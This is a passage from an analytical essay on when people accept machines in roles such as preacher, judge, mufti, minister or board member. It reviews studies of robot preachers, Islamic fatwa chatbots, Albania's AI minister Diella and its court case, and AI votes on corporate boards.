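Nearly all the stakes in these experiments were imaginary, except in those on cheating and punishment, where people could gain or lose small sums. A participant who earned 30 cents for deciding about Jason's spine had no reason to agonise over the choice. Bigman and Gray ask whether people would feel differently if their own child's life were at stake. Parents might be more attached to a human doctor, or they might care only about the success rate. Studies of robot preachers that measured real donations are among the few that observed people's behaviour where the question actually arose.

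The stories were also short and left out most of what people would normally know. "CompNet" was a supercomputer with no history, and participants weren't told who had built it, whether a prisoner could appeal or who would pay if it was wrong. They had to fill these gaps themselves, and may have pictured a computer from a film.

Most of the participants lived in a few rich, English-speaking countries. Bigman and Gray's came from the United States and Canada, Friis and Riley's from the United States, and those in the compliance study were Australian students or people living in the United States. Participants in the Moral Machine experiment came from many more countries but answered a different question. These experiments therefore provide almost no evidence about how a Ghanaian lineage head or a Shi'i layperson would react to a more accurate machine.

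The largest gap concerns standing. The experiments varied the machine's record, apparent feelings and role, but not who had given it the power to decide. Jason's story came closest, describing the computer as "charged with making the decision" without specifying by whom. Experimenters could test this by asking people to rate a human judge and then an AI judge under three descriptions: with no record given, with a record at least as good as the human's, and with that record plus the approval of an elected parliament.

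Suppose people rated the human judge 1.5 points higher than the AI when told nothing about the AI's record, 1.0 higher when told about it, and 0.4 higher when also told that parliament had approved the AI. Competence would then account for a third of the objection and standing for 40%. The remaining 27% would be the best available estimate of how much concerned the act itself. The experimenters would have to give each description to a different group, so that people didn't feel obliged to raise their rating each time. They would also need to match the source of approval to the participants, since a vote in parliament may mean little to people who think the power belongs to their elders or a religious court.

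## Where communities have let machines decide or advise

A few communities have given machines roles that many people would reserve for a human. Usually the machine recites, performs or advises, and a person makes any decision that follows. News reports often obscure this division of roles, so it helps to ask in each case what the machine has the power to decide.

### The robot preacher of Kodai-ji

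Kodai-ji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto that is more than 400 years old, has had an android preacher since 2019. The android, Mindar, takes the form of Kannon, the bodhisattva of mercy. *Robot Preachers Get Less Respect, Fewer Donations* describes a metal body and a silicone face with moving lips and blinking eyes. Scientists at Osaka University developed Mindar for 106 million yen, according to ZME Science. It always delivers the same 25-minute sermon on the Heart Sutra, a short and popular scripture. Tensho Goto, a priest at the temple, told reporters in 2019 that the robot would never die and could keep improving.

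Mindar decides nothing, because people wrote the sermon and it doesn't change. But listeners may expect a preacher to believe the words as well as speak them. Jackson, Yam and colleagues, in *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*, tested whether a robot preacher makes people less committed to their religion. They ran three studies:

1. **Kyoto.** Mindar and a human priest preached in adjacent buildings at Kodai-ji. As visitors left, research assistants gave them a questionnaire and 1,000 yen (about $8), and they could give any part of the money to the temple. The analysis left out 24 people who had come specially to see Mindar.
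2. **Singapore.** A Taoist temple used a robot preacher on some days and a human on others, chosen at random. Both gave the same sermon, from two chapters of the *Tao Te Ching*. Visitors received five Singapore dollars and could donate some or all of it.
3. **United States.** Christians read a sermon online and imagined hearing it at their own place of worship. Some believed that a preacher had written it and others that an AI program had. In fact Jackson had written it for the study.

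| | Kyoto | Singapore | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 398 | 239 | 274 |
| Credibility of the robot or AI | 3.12 out of 5 | 1.15 points below the human, on a 5-point scale | 4.40 out of 10 |
| Credibility of the human | 3.51 out of 5 | | 7.55 out of 10 |
| Religious commitment | 68% donated after the robot, 80% after the human | Donations about 27% lower after the robot | 5.41 out of 10 with the AI, 6.41 with the human |

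The credibility questions covered, for example, whether the preacher was a good religious role model and believed the sermon. Singapore visitors who had heard the robot also rated the temple 0.80 points less credible, and fewer agreed to hand out its flyers. A temple that delegates its preaching to a robot may therefore lose some standing with worshippers.

Each study has a different weakness. In Kyoto, people chose which building to enter, and only 39% of those who saw Mindar believed in God, compared with 62% of those who heard the priest. The difference in donations remained after Jackson and colleagues adjusted for belief, but the two sermons also differed. In Singapore, the researchers randomized days rather than individual visitors. The study lasted two weeks, so a few unusually generous days could have affected the result more than one would expect with 239 visitors. The American study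 kept the words identical but measured only what people thought they would feel.

The results still point the same way in three countries and three religions.

### Why the robot was less convincing

Jackson and colleagues draw on a theory that people learn most readily from those who take risks or make sacrifices for their beliefs. Someone who says a blue mushroom is safe is much more convincing after eating it. Priests who fast or stay celibate give similar evidence of their faith, but a robot's celibacy isn't evidence of faith because the robot gives up nothing.

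The American participants rated the AI author's mind at 3.28 out of 10 and the human's at 8.57. The results were consistent with a statistical model in which people saw less mind in the AI, so they found it less credible and less likeable, and therefore felt less committed. As with Bigman and Gray's studies, such a model can't establish that one judgment caused the next.

In Kyoto, the robot Mindar was associated with fewer donations among visitors who considered human preachers highly credible, but made no significant difference among those with a low opinion of them. The effect did not depend on how credible visitors found the robot. Mindar may therefore do the most harm in temples where people admire the priests.

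The American participants all read the same words, so a better sermon would not remove their objection. Their objection is closest to a reason based on the act itself, since listeners partly want to hear the preacher's own conviction. But people can give less money without thinking that a robot must not preach, and about two-thirds of visitors still gave something after hearing Mindar.

*Exposure to automation explains religious declines* reports that religion has declined fastest in the countries and regions with the most robots, even after adjusting for wealth and other technology. Most of its five studies were observational, so something else may cause part of the decline. In the last study, people who learned about advances in AI lost more religious conviction than those who learned about advances in science. Neither finding shows that robots in temples drive worshippers away, since most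 of the robots are in factories.

### Lamps, elephants and a robot monk

Hindu worship has used machines for longer, and for simpler tasks. Many temples have an electric device that beats a drum and rings bells during *aarti*, the waving of lamps before a deity. Families play recorded mantras at home. In 2017 an engineering company in Pune built a robotic arm that waved the lamp before the god Ganesha. Since 2023, some temples in Kerala have replaced the live elephants in their processions with mechanical ones, partly because captive elephants suffer and sometimes kill people.

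Holly Walters, an anthropologist who studies South Asian religion, wrote in 2023 that some devotees feared robots would replace worshippers. She also noted how much Hindu ritual depends on correct performance, which a machine may manage better than a person. Both points fit the older distinction between the sacrificer and the hired priest. A family that switches on the bells and then stands before the god has automated the music but is still worshipping. It is much less clear who is worshipping if nobody comes to the shrine.

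In 2026, South Korea's largest Buddhist order, the Jogye Order, "ordained" a humanoid robot named Gabi as a monk at a ceremony, according to Diario Panorama's *Un robot se convierte en monje budista en Corea del Sur* (2026). Mehmood's *The largest Buddhist sect has inducted the Gabi robot* (2026) reports that Gabi is to explain Buddhist teachings to the public alongside human monks.

A literal ordination of the robot Gabi would conflict with the old monastic code, which requires candidates to answer whether they are human. The question goes back to the story of a serpent who took human form to become a monk. A better test of Gabi's status than the word "ordained" would be whether the order counts it towards a quorum or lets it block an official act by objecting, powers it would not need to explain the teachings.

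The order seems to be using the robot for outreach. The Straits Times' *As South Korean Buddhism woos Gen Z, how hip is too hip?* (2026) groups the robot with festivals, fashion and electronic music as attempts to make Buddhism approachable. Some Buddhists dislike the commercialism and fear for the fundamentals of the faith. Many young people have come to the events, but the number of South Koreans who call themselves Buddhist has not changed. Japanese temples have a similar motive. They are losing members and hope AI will make Buddhism easier to approach, according to Ziegler's *Tempel in Japan kämpften mit KI-Mönchen gegen sinkende Mitgliederzahlen* (2026).

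Other religious robots are limited to companionship and prayer. *What about spiritual needs?* describes DarumaTO, a small round doll in the Zen tradition that plays quizzes and sings with lonely older people in Japan. Its Catholic counterpart, SanTO, looks like a statue of a saint. Jackson and colleagues mention a promise that SanTO would listen to confessions, but under canon law it could not absolve anyone. In 2017, a robot called BlessU-2 read out blessings in five languages in Wittenberg, where Luther taught. This is less of a challenge to doctrine, because Lutheran teaching does not restrict blessings to priests, though a Lutheran might still want a believer to give them.

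### Fatwas from a chatbot

Some Islamic authorities use machines to answer questions about religious law, within narrow limits. Dubai's Islamic affairs department launched a chatbot called Virtual Ifta in 2019. It could initially answer about 200 questions, all on prayer, and people who needed more could turn to a human mufti. At the Grand Mosque in Mecca, a robot called Manara answers common questions from a database that scholars have approved. If it has no answer, it connects the worshipper to a mufti by video.

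In both systems a scholar has already settled the law, and the machine finds the answer that fits the question. This is compatible with the International Islamic Fiqh Academy official's view of AI as an aid to scholars. Egypt's state fatwa office, Dar al-Ifta, has warned people against taking rulings from general-purpose chatbots, which compose new answers.

Matching a question to an answer still takes some judgment. Travellers may shorten certain prayers, but whether the rule applies to a particular traveller depends on the distance, the length of the stay and the school of law. Someone who asks only "Can I shorten my prayers on a work trip?" could get an answer that is correct for other travellers but not for them. A mufti would probably ask where the person was going and for how long. The handover rule at Mecca works only if the machine detects that it has no suitable answer, so it will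 not help if the machine mistakes a wrong answer for a suitable one.

A layperson may have a religious duty to follow a fatwa, which makes it more than ordinary advice. If people begin to treat a chatbot's answers the same way, the chatbot will have gained a mufti's influence without anyone deciding that it should.

### What asking for advice means

Young people ask AI about much more than religion. In 2026 the polling company Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion ("Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions", 404 Media, November 2026). About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so for most of them AI was an addition to human company.

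The 68% counts people who have asked a chatbot for advice, whether or not they followed it, so it doesn't show support for letting machines decide. It would include a 17-year-old who asks a chatbot whether to leave school, then asks her mother and a teacher, and stays, although she made the decision herself and may have ignored the chatbot. Someone who asked once, about a haircut, counts the same as someone who asks every day and always obeys.

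Even someone who always follows a machine's advice on some decisions may think that others belong to people. A teenager can let a chatbot settle a quarrel with a friend and still want a human judge if the police arrest him. Respondents to the Global Dialogues surveys similarly welcomed AI's help with community decisions much more often than they wanted AI to make them.

However, advice can gradually turn into delegation. A person who stops weighing the AI's answers has handed over the decision, even if she would still say she only asks for advice. Gallup could look for this by asking what people did the last time the AI's advice conflicted with their own view or a parent's. The 68% would be more worrying if most of them followed the AI without being able to give the reasons for its advice.

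### Albania's virtual minister

On 11 September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would be the minister responsible for public procurement. Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) records that Diella was to assess each bid for government contracts "independently and objectively". Rama promised that public tenders would be "100% free of corruption", AP reported. He later said a machine might help because it was hard to be totally fair "in a country of cousins", Koha reported.

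Nyilasy and colleagues found the same attraction in their study of compliance, where people preferred a machine if the human had a conflict of interest. But the people who build an AI can have conflicts of interest too. The National Agency for the Information Society built Diella, which began as a chatbot in January 2025. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials of that agency of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. The accusations concern the agency's own contracts and don't establish that anyone tampered with Diella, but they show why bidders would need to know who can change its data and scoring.

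Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of two presidential decrees that mentioned the virtual minister. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure, and given the prime minister a responsibility for it, without any basis in the constitution. By a majority, the court rejected the request on 8 October 2026. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) reproduces the decision, which considered three possible grounds for review:

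1. The court can review general rules, but the wording on Diella affected only the prime minister and created no new powers.
2. It can settle disputes between branches of the state, but the members of parliament were not a party to one.
3. It can examine whether someone is eligible for a constitutional office, but here there was no office-holder to examine.

The judges added that the use of AI cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. In their full reasons, published on 9 November, they described Diella as a program without legal capacity and a tool for processing procurement data, according to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). The rules on who may become a minister therefore did not apply to it. Two dissenting judges would have struck down the provisions as unconstitutional.

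So the decrees survived because, in law, they had not made Diella a minister. Diella therefore cannot sign an award with legal effect. A public body and its officials must do that, and the prime minister answers for the program. The opposition lost, but the ruling supports much of its argument about Diella's standing, since a government cannot give a machine public power simply by calling it a minister.

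The government now describes Diella's role more modestly. When Rama presented a new procurement system in November 2026, he spoke of work that was about to begin. According to *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a page from the government's Media and Information Agency, Diella will gather each company's records from more than 40 public registers, so that businesses no longer have to collect the paperwork. It will also supervise technical specifications, spending limits and the evaluation of bids, while decision-making "will remain human". Kokonozi (2026) reports in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* that a second assistant, Gjoni, will soon join Diella.

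Fourteen months after the announcement, Diella's main role in judging bids was still a plan. Rama also said that contracts negotiated without open competition had fallen from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% in the past year. But most of that period came before Diella existed, so Diella can hardly explain the improvement.

Most policies on automation put a human in charge of checking the machine, but Albanian officials evaluate bids "under the supervision" of one. Suppose Diella ranks a bid for a school roof third, and an official thinks it is the best. She may choose it, but she will have to explain her choice to an anti-corruption system, whereas nobody will ask her why she agreed. In a country with a serious corruption problem, this pressure to agree with the ranking may do a lot of good. Albania could show how strong the pressure is by publishing how often officials depart from the ranking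 and what happens to them when they do.

### Machines with a vote

In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, said that it had appointed a program called VITAL to its board. Hong Kong law did not recognise a program as a director, so the firm treated VITAL as an observer without a legal vote. But the partners agreed not to invest in a company unless VITAL's analysis supported it. This gave the program something close to a veto, which is more power than most directors have.

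Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced in October 2025 that an AI system called SKAI would have a vote on its board. That vote would usually change nothing, but it would decide the outcome if the human members split evenly, and nobody could sue SKAI or remove it for negligence as they might a human director. The human members could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance that a motion needs a majority of their own votes.

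Arbitration, in which the parties to a dispute agree to let a private person settle it, is a more cautious example. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue only in writing. The system analyses the documents and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews and signs. Both parties must agree to use it. Their consent answers part of the objection from standing, since an arbitrator's power comes from the parties, but a defendant in a criminal court has given no such consent.

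In all these cases, the machine's title does not accurately reflect its power. Diella is called a minister but has no legal authority. VITAL could stop an investment, although it was officially an observer.

### What reports of new machines leave out

Most of these cases are known because someone wanted publicity. Temples invite reporters to see their new robots, and prime ministers do the same for a virtual minister. In October 2025 Rama said that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 children, by which he meant digital assistants for his party's members of parliament. The remark was reported worldwide, but it included nothing about how the government evaluated bids. Few reporters check two years later whether a machine is still in use.

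Novelty can distort behaviour as well as coverage. Once Jackson and colleagues controlled for how little mind, credibility and likeability people saw in the AI, the AI sermon was associated with more commitment, not less. They suggest novelty may explain this result. People may go to hear a robot preacher once out of curiosity, so a full hall in the first month is weak evidence that they accept it. Some of the hostility might also fade as robots become familiar.

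The communities in the news are also unusual. *Robots monjes con inteligencia artificial que ya existen en el mundo* (Alvear, 2026) lists temples from China to South Korea where robots recite sermons, answer questions or join ceremonies. Japan alone has more than 70,000 Buddhist temples. If 100 of them had robots, that would be about one in 700, and the rest might have refused one, been unable to afford one or never thought about it. Refusals rarely make the news, so nobody can tell from press reports how common acceptance is.

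Researchers could get better evidence by choosing a district first and then visiting every temple, mosque or public office in it. They could record what each machine may decide, who can overrule it, how often they do, and whether people still use it after a year. They would also need to ask about machines that people use without saying so. A minister who writes Sunday's sermon with a language model has good reason to keep quiet about it, because the American participants thought less of the same sermon when they believed an AI had written it.
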